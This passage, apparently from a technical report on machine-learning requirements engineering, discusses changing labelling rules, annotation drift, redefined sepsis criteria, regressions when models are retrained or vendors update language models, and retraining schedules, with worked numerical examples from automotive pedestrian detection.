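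Variation in the data was especially hard to specify. An interviewee at the annotation company asked how anyone could tell whether a dataset had "enough variety of children", and not just enough children. A thousand images of children might all show one school class on one morning. An engineer could measure variety by the size of the children in the image, their surroundings or the conditions around the car, and each measure could give a different answer. At a workshop on the findings, variation received about five of the 46 votes cast on data problems, and the correctness of the data received two. There were too few votes to show which problem is worse, but the result is consistent with the interviews.

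Without agreed measures, carmakers and suppliers had trouble writing contracts. Carmakers pressed one supplier for better-defined quality metrics, which it found very hard to provide. An interviewee who worked on vision systems described customers who demanded that the system never miss a pedestrian. Other clients specified exactly how accurate the labels had to be, but then sent images that nobody could label that accurately.

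These difficulties matter for change because every revision to a fixed contract has to be negotiated. One interviewee's company had chosen suppliers partly because they could adapt the work "without getting into a commercial discussion". The evidence comes from one country's car industry, and the researchers found interviewees partly through their own contacts. It shows how these problems arise, but not how common they are elsewhere.

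### Labelling rules that change during a project

The more recent *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025; RE stands for requirements engineering) draws on 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations, held between September 2024 and February 2025. One company makes cars, three sell systems to carmakers, and two work for such suppliers and specialise in annotation and quality assurance. The interviewees include both people who order labels and people who produce them. Two of the researchers had also worked on the Swedish study.

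Saeeda and colleagues sorted the difficulties into five groups: rare cases that the rules do not cover, ambiguous rules, rules that change, rules that differ between teams, and shortages of money, staff, time and suitable tools. They gave changing rules moderate priority, below rare cases, ambiguity and shortages. But these problems are connected, because teams often revise a rule after labellers run into a rare case or an ambiguity.

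One of the study's examples is whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. If the guidelines do not cover this, labellers may disagree. Once a reviewer notices and the client decides, the labellers need a new rule, and the images they have already labelled may violate it. An interviewee at an annotation company said the team then adds a new property and sends finished batches back for correction. New regulations, new technology and changes in what clients want can also lead to new rules and corrections.

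Such updates were often informal. Labellers had to adapt without revised documents or training, and sometimes without a tool that could record the new property. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) reports that information is also lost as it passes between clients, quality reviewers and labellers, and that labellers often do not know what the data are for. A labeller who knows that the boxes will train a braking system has a good reason to mark the construction worker even if the guidelines do not say whether to.

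The cost of rework is uncertain. A data scientist at a supplier told Saeeda and colleagues that fixing errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as proper labelling at the start. This is one person's figure and concerns labelling done too cheaply, so it is a poor guide to the cost of changing a rule.

Saeeda and colleagues report that companies keep their guidelines under version control, but they also list missing version control as a cause of inconsistent labels. One head of research they interviewed could not trace which version of the annotations had caused which problem, and wanted a record of which version of the guidelines each batch followed. Both statements about version control can be true if a company numbers its guidelines but does not record the number with each batch.

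### A new rule in numbers

Suppose that the detector's test images contain 10,000 labelled pedestrians and that it finds 9,500 of them, exactly 95%. The labelling rule leaves out people pushing bicycles. The carmaker then decides to include them, since the pedestrian whom Uber's test car killed in 2018 was pushing one. Labellers go through the test images again and add 400 people, of whom the detector finds 80. Its recall is now

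(9,500 + 80) / (10,000 + 400) = 9,580 / 10,400 ≈ 92.1%

As with the scooter riders, the detector now fails although neither the model nor the wording of the requirement has changed.

Precision, by contrast, rises under the new rule. If the detector makes 10,000 marks and 9,500 are correct under the old rule, precision is 95.0%. The old rule counts the 80 marks on people pushing bicycles as false alarms. The new rule counts them as correct, which raises precision to 95.8%.

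Relabelling takes time, and the score depends on how much the labellers have finished. When they have added 200 of the 400 people, and the detector finds 40 of those 200, its recall is 9,540 out of 10,200, or 93.5%. A team that recalculates the score every week would see a gradual decline, much like one caused by a distribution shift. The team could easily miss the real cause unless it records which labels it used each time.

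The same problem affects comparisons between models. Suppose the carmaker retrains the detector, and the new version finds 9,450 of the original 10,000 pedestrians and 340 of the 400 people pushing bicycles.

| Model | Recall, old labels | Recall, new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.0% | 92.1% |
| Retrained | 94.5% | 94.1% |

On the new labels, recall has risen by two points, and the car detects 210 more people in the same images. Recall seems to have fallen, from 95.0% to 94.1%, if the carmaker compares last year's published score with this year's. But the retrained model also misses 50 more of the pedestrians in the old labels. To see both effects, the carmaker has to keep both sets of labels and test both models on each.

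### Annotation drift

Labels can also change meaning without anyone deciding to change them. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) uses the term annotation drift for a change over time in how people annotate data. It can follow a new procedure, but it also happens when new labellers replace old ones or when the same people gradually change their habits. One interviewee's example was a temperature that one person would call hot and another mild. If the second person takes over the job, the records will show fewer hot days even though the weather is the same.

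Côté and colleagues interviewed 42 practitioners and analysed 36 of the interviews. Only a few interviewees described annotation drift, so the study documents that it happens but not how often. Interviewees recommended a standard procedure and clear guidelines to reduce it.

In a dataset, annotation drift looks like concept shift because similar images receive different labels at different times. In concept shift, the right answer has changed and the model should learn the new one. If the labels have drifted unintentionally, a model retrained on the latest ones will learn the labellers' new habit even though the right answer hasn't changed.

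One way to detect the drift is to give current labellers some old images, without showing them the old labels, and compare the results. A common measure of agreement is kappa:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of objects on which the two sets of labels agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

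A high overall kappa can hide a changed labelling rule. Suppose the old images contain 20,000 objects, of which the earlier labellers called 10,000 pedestrians. The current labellers agree on all of those but also include 400 people pushing bicycles. The two groups agree on 19,600 objects, so p<sub>o</sub> is 0.98. Chance agreement is 0.5, which makes kappa 0.96, even though the groups disagree about every person pushing a bicycle. The carmaker needs to measure agreement separately for each kind of object that might cause a dispute.

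Interviewees in the study by Saeeda and colleagues used kappa and similar measures of agreement between annotators, but found agreement on rare cases difficult to judge because there was often no definitive right answer. Agreement also has to take priority over precisely drawn boxes. People in the Swedish interviews worried less about boxes that were two pixels out than about one type of object receiving different classes because "hundreds of annotation people have interpreted the specifications differently".

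### Training on old and new labels together

A carmaker that changes its labelling rule usually has many images labelled under the old one. If it simply adds new images to them, the model receives contradictory examples. For instance, a person pushing a bicycle may have a box in the new images but not in the old ones. A detector in training normally treats any area without a box as background, so it is rewarded for marking that person in the new images and penalised for doing so in the old ones.

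The result can be worse than a compromise. Let s be the share of people pushing bicycles who have a box, and let p be the model's confidence that such a person is a pedestrian. A standard training procedure minimises the average loss

−s ln p − (1 − s) ln(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = s. If 30% of these people have a box, the model's confidence settles near 0.3. A detector that marks only objects with a confidence of at least 0.5 would then ignore nearly all of them, despite the new labels. Once the share passes 50%, it would start to mark most of them.

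This calculation assumes that the model cannot distinguish old images from new ones, but often it can. If all the old images come from one city and the new ones from another, the model may learn to mark people pushing bicycles only in the second city. A real model's confidence also varies from one person to the next, so the change at 50% would be less abrupt.

Public driving datasets follow conflicting labelling rules. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (Kennerley, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2025) compares three of them. Cityscapes has separate boxes for a cyclist and the bicycle, while Waymo and nuImages use a single box for both, but each assigns it to a different class. Waymo's class "vehicle" covers five classes in Cityscapes and nine in nuImages. Anyone who merges the three datasets without converting the labels trains a model on three different sets of rules.

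Researchers have begun to treat changing definitions as a separate learning problem. *CLEO* (2024), from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and the car supplier ZF, distinguishes this problem from the two usual ones, teaching a model about new surroundings and teaching it entirely new classes. Existing methods for adding classes have shortcomings when the meaning of an old class changes.

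### Relabelling, converting or discarding

The carmaker can have people relabel the old images, convert the old labels with a rule or program, or discard them. Relabelling costs more if the new rule is wider, as with people pushing bicycles. The old boxes are still right, but labellers have to search whole images for missing ones. If the new rule is narrower, they only have to check existing boxes.

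Suppose the carmaker has a million old training images and a labeller needs 20 seconds to check each one. Checking them all takes about 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work for one person. If the old labels include bicycles, and 4% of the images have that label, labellers can check just those 40,000 images in about 220 hours, but they will not find people whose bicycles the first labellers missed.

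Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies*, asked whether money for labelling is better spent relabelling old images or labelling new ones. Among makers of driving datasets, Mapillary relabelled its existing street images when it went from 66 classes to 116, while the makers of Argoverse labelled new data when they split classes such as "bus" to single out school buses.

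In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues used photographs of living things from the iNaturalist collection. They first trained a model on 50,000 photographs sorted into 123 broad groups. The task then changed to telling 810 species apart, and the budget covered species labels for 50,000 photographs. They continued training the earlier model in several ways.

| Training data for the new task | Accuracy |
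|---|---|
| Old photographs, relabelled by species | 71.3% |
| New photographs, labelled by species | 73.6% |
| New photographs by species, plus old ones with their old labels | 83.0% |
| The same, with the best method for linking old and new labels | 84.3% |
| All 100,000 photographs labelled by species | 84.5% |

The old labels were still useful because they narrowed down the possible species. If an old label gives only the broad group, training can require the model's probabilities for the species in that group to add up to nearly 1. With this information, the model did almost as well as one trained on twice as many species labels.

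Lin and colleagues' conclusion that one should always label new data is too strong for the carmaker. They assumed that an old image costs as much to label as a new one, which is false if labellers need to check only the old images with bicycles. In their species data, each new label also fell within one old group. On Mapillary's street images, where the new version merged some classes and split others, the gains were much smaller, and the method that relied on the links between old and new labels did no better than simple joint training. The experiments covered whole-image and pixel-by-pixel labels, but not boxes.

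Part of the idea also applies to the detector. The old boxes still mark pedestrians, but a person near a bicycle who has no box may now count as one. The carmaker could keep training on the old images but exclude their areas around bicycles from the loss, so that the model learns about such areas only from new images.

Kennerley and colleagues converted labels between datasets automatically. They trained a separate detector on each dataset and used it to label the other datasets' images under the rules of the dataset it was trained on. Another model then combined these labels with the human ones to relabel every dataset under one chosen set of rules. They measured the benefit in average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that summarises precision across different levels of recall. With 3,000 images from each dataset, the score on Cityscapes rose from 55.2, for a detector trained on Cityscapes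 alone, to 59.6. It rose from 44.6 to 47.9 on Waymo and from 39.2 to 41.5 on nuImages.

The comparison shows that converted data can be better than no extra data, but not how close the converted labels come to human relabelling. When Kennerley and colleagues added converted images to an already large dataset, the score fell slightly and recovered only with longer training. The method also needs a target dataset that already follows the desired rules, so a carmaker with a new rule would first have to label some images by hand.

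Conversion is easiest if the original labels are detailed. If labellers had recorded people pushing bicycles as a separate class, the carmaker could have changed the meaning of "pedestrian" by adding that class to a list, without looking at any image again. One interviewee in the Swedish study tried to make datasets last longer by specifying many classes. But an interviewee at an annotation company told Saeeda and colleagues that more complex rules lead to more errors. And nobody can foresee every distinction that a later rule will need.

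Discarding the old data avoids contradictions at once but can remove images that are hard to replace. One of Côté and colleagues' interviewees lost a lot of data after a change of procedure because the old records could not be converted to the new standard. The detector's old images may show the only heavy snowfall in three winters.

The carmaker can keep some old labels in the training set if the training method allows for them, but it should have people relabel the whole test set under the new rule, because the test set defines what the 95% means. This is feasible because the test set is usually far smaller than the training set.

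### A changed medical definition: sepsis

In medicine, an official body of experts may change the definition used to label data. Sepsis, for example, is a life-threatening condition in which an abnormal response to an infection damages the patient's organs. Researchers who train models to predict it often compute the labels from hospital records, so a new definition can change which patients count as positive examples.

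Under the earlier definition, a patient had sepsis if a suspected or proven infection came with a general inflammatory response, which doctors recognised from temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cells. According to *External validation of the Phoenix Sepsis Score*, an international group introduced a new definition for adults in 2016, Sepsis-3, based on large groups of patients in the United States and Germany. The main criterion for Sepsis-3, according to *Early Detection of Sepsis With Machine Learning Techniques*, is that an infection raises the patient's SOFA score, which measures the failure of six organ systems, by at least two points.

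The two definitions produce very different labels. According to *Data-driven discovery of a novel sepsis pre-shock state predicts impending septic shock*, up to 90% of intensive-care patients meet the older inflammatory criteria at some point in their stay. The study also found that labels under the older definition switched on and off much more often. A single new heart-rate measurement could change them, whereas the SOFA score uses the worst values from the previous 24 hours. The study suggested that all earlier work based on the older definition might need to be re-evaluated.

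The review *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* points out that the definition of sepsis affects the time of onset as well as the number of patients counted as having it. Suppose a hospital requires a warning at least three hours before sepsis begins, and a model gives one at 10:00. If one definition puts the onset at 9:00 and another at 15:00, the warning comes an hour after onset under the first and five hours before it under the second, so it meets the requirement only under the second.

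People can implement the same official definition differently in code. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, found that small differences in how researchers applied Sepsis-3 markedly affected how well models appeared to predict sepsis. Two hospitals that both require a model to detect "80% of sepsis cases" under Sepsis-3 may therefore be setting different requirements.

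Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, also had to choose a definition for its sepsis model, one of the most widely used. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic released a second version in November 2022 that learns from each hospital's own data, with labels based on Sepsis-3. A hospital that still counted cases under the older definition would be testing this model against labels it wasn't trained to predict.

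The definitions of sepsis are still changing. New criteria for children replaced the 2005 criteria in 2024, and *Comparison of 2005 and 2024 diagnostic criteria* reports substantial differences in which children each set identifies. For adults, the SOFA score changed in October 2025. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* explains that the new version revises the assessment of all six organ systems, so different patients may be diagnosed with sepsis even though Sepsis-3 still requires a two-point rise in the score.

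Hospitals, unlike the carmaker, can use a program to relabel years of patient records without anyone rereading them, provided the records contain the necessary measurements. But the kidney part of the new score depends partly on urine output relative to body weight. A hospital that did not record weights cannot fully recompute the score for its old patients, so it has to estimate the missing values or leave those patients out.

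## Retraining and replacing the model

Once the carmaker has new images or a new labelling rule, it trains a new version of the detector. The new version may meet the written requirement by a wider margin than the old one and still miss people the old one found.

### Fixed errors and new errors

Suppose both versions run on the same 10,000 labelled pedestrians. The old version finds 9,500 of them, or 95%, and the new one finds 9,600, or 96%. The new version finds 300 people whom the old one missed but misses 200 whom the old one found.

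| | New version finds | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version found | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old version missed | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

Half of the new version's 400 misses are new. Readers can't work this out from the two percentages, which determine only the difference between the number of repaired misses and the number of new ones. The scores would be the same with 100 repairs and no new misses, or with 500 repairs and 400 new misses. If the two versions made their misses independently, the new one would miss 4% of the 9,500 people the old one got right, which is 380.

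A regression is a case or requirement that the old version handled and the new one does not. Programmers have long rerun old tests after every change to catch regressions, and a failed test usually leads them to a faulty line of code. No faulty line caused the 200 new misses, because training adjusted all the model's weights together.

### What an update does to its users

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, borrowed a term from software, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Their example is a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. The software is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor does not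 know about these errors, so she may make wrong decisions about some of these patients.

Their compatibility score is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. For the detector, it is 9,300 / 9,500, or 97.9%.

Bansal and colleagues measured the effect on people by hiring online workers to play a game in which a simulated assistant advised them whether objects were defective. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could also have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. The assistant was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted its advice would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average. To earn money, players had to learn which objects the assistant got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. Players earned more if the update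 introduced no new errors. If it introduced new ones, they did worse than players whose assistant had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. The game shows that a more accurate model can make a team perform worse, but it was deliberately simple, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for doctors or drivers.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how compatible a model is with its predecessor after ordinary retraining. They trained one model on 200 examples and its successor on 5,000. For a simple model that predicts deaths in hospital, AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the compatibility score was only 40%. Few real products start from 200 examples, so this is an extreme case.

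### Training against negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (*Positive-Congruent Training*, 2020) call a test case that changes from right to wrong a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that change this way, and it is 2% for the detector. They compared two copies of one large image classifier, trained on the same photographs from different random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences are negative flips, replacing one copy with the other causes negative flips in 5.2% of cases without improving accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, an early network, with a far more accurate one still caused negative flips in about 3% of cases.

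Developers can try to prevent negative flips during training. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty that makes an error cost more if the old model had the case right. Yan and colleagues tested a penalty of the same form on two image collections. It lowered the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 5.7% on one and raised it from 7.8% to 11.1% on the other. Their own method, focal distillation, instead penalises the new model for giving different outputs from the old one. The weight of this penalty for each training image is

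α + β · 1(old model right)

where the last term is 1 if the old model classified the image correctly and 0 if not. The new model therefore imitates the old one mainly where the old one was right. On the first collection, this reduced the negative flip rate to 2.35%, while the overall error rate was 30.5% instead of 30.3%. Averaging the outputs of many networks reduced it further, to 1.7%, but took 187 million parameters instead of 12 million, which is a poor fit for a cheap chip in a car.

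According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), some later methods train the new model under a cap on the negative flip rate, while others keep the old model running and choose between the two models' answers case by case. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) reports that robustness, the ability to stay correct when someone tampers with the input, can regress separately from accuracy. For example, a new detector might find every person in the test images yet be easier than the old one to fool with a pattern printed on a coat.

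### Why unwritten requirements suffer most

All these methods need labelled cases, so they protect only the behaviour those cases capture. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good test scores. These models can differ in anything the test does not measure, and arbitrary details such as the random starting values determine which one the developers get.

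D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in such details, for tasks in vision, medical imaging, language and health records. The models in each set scored similarly on ordinary test data, but their scores varied on stress tests, such as tests on subgroups or altered images. This variation distinguishes underspecification from the distribution shifts described earlier. If unsuitable training data were the only problem, models trained in the same way should all fail in the same way.

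Retraining therefore affects written and unwritten requirements differently. The carmaker rejects any version that finds fewer than 95% of pedestrians, so every version it releases meets that requirement on the test set. But no one measures whether a version meets the unwritten requirements, so the carmaker may release a new version that fails one the old version met.

The overall score can hide such a loss, as it hid the low detection rate for children. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 test pedestrians carry umbrellas, and the new version finds 65 of them where the old one found 95. The 30 extra misses alone would lower the overall detection rate by 0.3 points, and small gains among the other pedestrians would more than offset that.

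Some unwritten requirements come from other software. Suppose the braking component uses the height of the detector's box around a person to estimate how far away that person is. If the new version draws boxes 10% taller, everyone seems about 9% nearer and the car brakes too early, even though recall is unchanged. Engineers had tuned the brakes to the old boxes, so nobody wrote down how tightly the boxes must fit.

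D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for every required behaviour that the ordinary test does not guarantee, though somebody has to think of a behaviour before it can be tested. They also found signs that enforcing such behaviour need not lower the score on the ordinary test.

### Requirements left out of a prompt

Many developers now use another company's large language model instead of training their own. They describe what they want in a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to requirements that the prompt leaves out.

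They chose three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining computer code. For each they compiled 20 requirements, such as that travel advice should mention visa rules. They drew candidates from published prompts, brainstorming by a language model, and errors in the outputs of smaller models. Three people then reviewed the candidates, and a requirement was kept if at least one of them considered it important. A short program or a language model checked whether each output met each requirement. On a sample, the language-model checks agreed with human judgement 95.6% of the time.

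Each prompt in the main experiments included 10 of the 20 requirements for its task. The researchers varied the selection so that every requirement appeared in the same number of prompts. They could then compare how often a model met each requirement when the prompt included it and when it did not.

In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on format requirements, such as starting with a summary, and much worse on requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning about the weather. On average, leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6%.

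Yang and colleagues studied updates by comparing the May, August and November 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3. They kept the prompts the same and measured how often the models met each requirement before and after every possible update within a family. Most results were stable or improved, but in 22.9% of cases the new model met the requirement less often. Drops of more than 20% affected 5.9% of requirements when the prompt did not state them, nearly twice the rate when it did. The first GPT-4o update made product descriptions 48% less likely to be easy to skim.

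Writing every requirement into the prompt makes models less reliable at meeting them. With a single requirement in the prompt, models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average and Llama 3.3 only 79.7%, so an average GPT-4o output broke nearly three of the 19. A few requirements conflicted with each other, but models also met many others less often without any obvious conflict. For example, GPT-4o became 81% less likely to use analogies and examples when explaining code.

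Yang and colleagues therefore tried leaving some requirements out of the prompt. A search program tested different subsets on Llama 3.3 and kept the one with the best results across all 20 requirements. On average, the model met the requirements 3.8% more often, and the prompts became more than 40% shorter. This works because the model already meets some requirements by default. But an update may change those defaults, so the developer has to keep checking the omitted requirements and repeat the search for each new model.

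The models date from 2024, and the prompts were synthetic. Later models may follow long prompts better, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current products. The gap between stated and unstated requirements is more likely to last, because vendors have reason to improve instruction following but cannot preserve every default that some application relies on.

### When a vendor changes the model

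A company that builds on a hosted model does not control when or how the model changes. Some vendors replace the model without changing its name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that providers publish release notes but rarely say which behaviour will stay compatible or what has regressed. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes programs that fail because the updated model no longer returns its answers in the format they require. The paper recommends using a fixed, dated version where the vendor offers one, and rerunning the whole test suite at every update.

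Using a fixed version of a model only postpones the change, because the provider eventually retires that version. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only about two weeks for previews. On 14 October 2026, it gave three months' notice that two of the three GPT-4o versions Yang and colleagues tested will shut down on 14 January 2027. It recommends a GPT-6-generation model as the replacement. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*. On 23 November 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, after which requests to that model will fail.

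The settings available to developers can change too. Developers often set "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, to zero so that tests are easier to repeat. Anthropic removed this setting in the October 2026 version of its interface and advises developers to guide the model through the prompt instead. An application that relied on the setting needs another way to get repeatable answers, or tests that allow for variation.

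### Regressions in recent models

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) measured regressions in models as recent as Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in 2026. The models graded a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, and a grade was correct if it matched a human's. The two prompts stayed the same. One asked for a grade directly, and the other had the model work through a list of questions about the passage.

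With the direct prompt, moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 turned 2.3% of the grades from right to wrong, and moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini turned 28.0%. Yu and colleagues describe such figures as shares of the grades that the old model had right, but this does not fit their other results. GPT-4o mini graded about 58% of the passages correctly and GPT-5 mini about 37%, a fall of 21 points. Losing 28% of the old model's correct grades would explain a fall of only 16 points. The numbers fit if 28.0% is a share of all grades, in which case the new model got wrong nearly half of the passages that the old one had graded correctly. With the question-based prompt, the same update slightly raised the share of correct grades, so whether the newer model is better depends on how the application uses it.

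Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied smaller models that anyone can download. On 3,000 multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. However, the new model missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old model had answered correctly, while correctly answering about 430 that the old model had missed. Some of the 365 lost answers were probably lucky guesses. On school mathematics problems, most of which the old model solved, the new model missed only 2.6% of the problems the old one had solved.

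The two percentages in the last columns below can differ widely when the old model is often wrong.

| Update | Right before and after | Newly wrong, of all cases | Newly wrong, of those right before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector example | 95% and 96% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Same image classifier trained twice (Yan and colleagues) | 69.8% and 69.7% | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, multiple choice (Sheng and Lu) | 41.5% and 43.6% | 12.2% | 29.3% |
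| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash, direct prompt (Yu and colleagues) | about 49% for both | 2.3% | about 5% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, direct prompt (Yu and colleagues) | 58% and 37% | 28.0% | about 48% |

Some flips may be noise. Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini models three times and found that the overall scores hardly changed, but individual grades can change in both directions without moving the total much. Running the old model twice and counting the flips between runs would give a baseline. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the 2.3% comes from the update.

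Sheng and Lu also tested whether an application could recognise risky cases and send them back to the old model. No single warning sign worked for every task and update. In three trials, they sent the riskiest 10% of cases to the old model. The warning signs caught between 27% and 31% of the negative flips, but the old model also got some cases wrong that the new one would have got right. Only one trial, on 164 programming problems, showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. The method also stops working once the vendor retires the old model.

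### On schedule or on alarm

A company that trains its own model can choose when to replace it. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining triggered by either of two alarms, using 3,933 simulated runs. One alarm went off when recent errors exceeded a limit, and the other used the change-detection algorithm ADWIN. In the main simulation, the relationship between inputs and correct answers changed halfway through a stream of 10,000 cases, and each method could retrain the model at most 5, 10 or 20 times. The table gives average accuracy after the change for models that were not updated between retrainings.

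| When the model retrains | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When errors exceed a limit | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN raises an alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The alarms did worse than the schedule after sudden and gradual changes because the error limit reacted to noise and used up most of its retrainings before anything had changed, while ADWIN often missed gradual change and left most of its retrainings unused. The alarms did slightly better than the schedule when conditions switched back and forth, but that difference could be chance.

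The result depends on the cap. A carmaker that could retrain after every false alarm would lose less by relying on alarms. Dasari also used a simple linear model and assumed that the right answer arrives immediately after each prediction. Late answers would delay the alarms further, but they would also leave scheduled retraining with older data. A schedule is also limited by how long it takes to train and install a model. If that takes 520 steps and the schedule calls for a new model every 500, every second retraining has to be skipped.

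When the model instead learned a little from every new case, the choice of schedule or alarm made no practical difference, and never retraining worked just as well. Dasari recommends continuous learning where feasible. This advice is doubtful for a system with safety requirements, because every case produces a slightly different model and nobody can test each one before it goes into use. Dasari measured accuracy after the change, not negative flips.

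A retraining decision also has to include the harm that retraining itself can do. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives a simple rule. Let P be the probability that the world has changed, C the cost of an update, including possible regressions, and B the cost of keeping an outdated model. Waiting costs P × B on average, so a company should retrain when

P > C / B

If an update costs a bank €50,000 and an outdated credit model would cost it €400,000, the bank should retrain once the probability that the model is outdated exceeds 12.5%. If updates also cause €50,000 worth of regressions, the threshold doubles to 25%. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) forecasts how well the model will perform instead of determining whether a shift has happened, and weighs the expected mistakes against the cost of retraining.

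Neither approach is enough for the detector. Once it finds fewer than 95% of pedestrians, the carmaker has to act even if an update is expensive. A reasonable compromise is to test on a schedule, or sooner if an alarm goes off, and retrain when the result comes close to 95%. In Rahman and Tabassum's yearly review of credit models, the date of the check was similarly separate from the decision to retrain.

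### What to hold fixed and which regressions to accept

To find out what an update has broken, the carmaker has to run both versions on the same images with the same labels. Otherwise, a new labelling rule will look like a regression. Changing one thing at a time also helps. If an update combines new training images, a new network and a new confidence cutoff, nobody can tell which change caused the 200 new misses.

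A confidence of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in two models, so comparing them at the same cutoff can be misleading. Engineers can adjust the cutoff until both versions produce the same number of false alarms, then compare how many pedestrians each one detects.

Training the new version several times from different starting values shows how many flips come from chance alone. It also lets the carmaker compare candidates that all find about 96% of pedestrians and select the one with the fewest serious new misses. The carmaker should then count that candidate's misses again on images not used in the selection, since it may have done well on the first set by luck.

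A ban on all regressions would be too strict. The only sure way to meet it is to keep the old model, along with the 300 misses that the new one fixes. But some of the 200 new misses matter more than others. Failing to detect a person on a distant pavement is less dangerous than failing to detect a child in the car's path. Misses scattered across all conditions are also easier to accept than the same number at one type of crossing where drivers have learned to rely on the car.

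The carmaker can turn these judgements into requirements for the update. It might allow no new misses on a list of critical scenes, limit how far the detection rate may fall for any group, and have engineers review every remaining flip. Small groups again limit what a test can prove. If the new version finds all 300 children that the old one found, the true share of newly missed children could still be as high as 1%, with 95% confidence.

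If an update turns out badly, the carmaker may want to bring back the old version, but that is also an update and causes its own regressions. The car would again detect the 200 people whom the new version misses, but it would miss the 300 whom only the new version finds. Yu and colleagues found that with Meta's models, too, going back caused more regressions than updating. With the direct prompt, moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 turned 6.7% of the grades from right to wrong, while moving back did this to 21.8%.

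## How use after deployment changes what people ask for

Once a detector is in use, engineers and customers learn things they did not know when they wrote its requirements. Suppose the carmaker releases the detector and drivers complain that the car brakes at bus stops. Where the road bends, people waiting on the pavement are straight ahead of the camera, so the car brakes for them. The detector has marked every person correctly. The requirements rule out unwanted braking, but nobody has said whether this braking is unwanted. The engineers watch some recordings and decide that the car should ignore anyone on the pavement. Twenty recordings later they see a child run from the pavement into the road, and they narrow the exception to people who are standing still, a requirement they could not have described before they saw the recordings.

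### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this effect criteria drift. They had built EvalGen, a tool for developers who use a large language model in a product and need automatic checks on its output. The developer supplies the prompt, and GPT-4 suggests criteria in ordinary language, such as a maximum length. The developer can edit or delete these criteria and add others. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, each either a short program or a prompt that has a language model judge the output. Meanwhile, the developer grades sample outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches those grades.

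The match depends on two numbers. Coverage, C, is the share of bad outputs that the checks reject, and the false failure rate, F, is the share of good outputs that they reject. The score is the harmonic mean of C and 1 − F:

2C(1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

In a trial on 100 product descriptions, EvalGen, which has people choose the criteria, produced four checks that caught 73% of the bad descriptions and wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. An earlier tool that chose its criteria without asking anyone used nine checks and caught 49% of the bad descriptions, with the same rate of wrong failures. On summaries of 84 calls between doctors and patients, both tools caught 33% of the bad summaries. Human choice of criteria therefore helped in one of the two trials.

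The researchers then watched nine practitioners, all of whom had built products with language models, use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. Their task was to write checks for a program that ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 tweets. The program picked out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each tweet and described each one in a sentence. The prompt included an instruction not to extract hashtags as entities.

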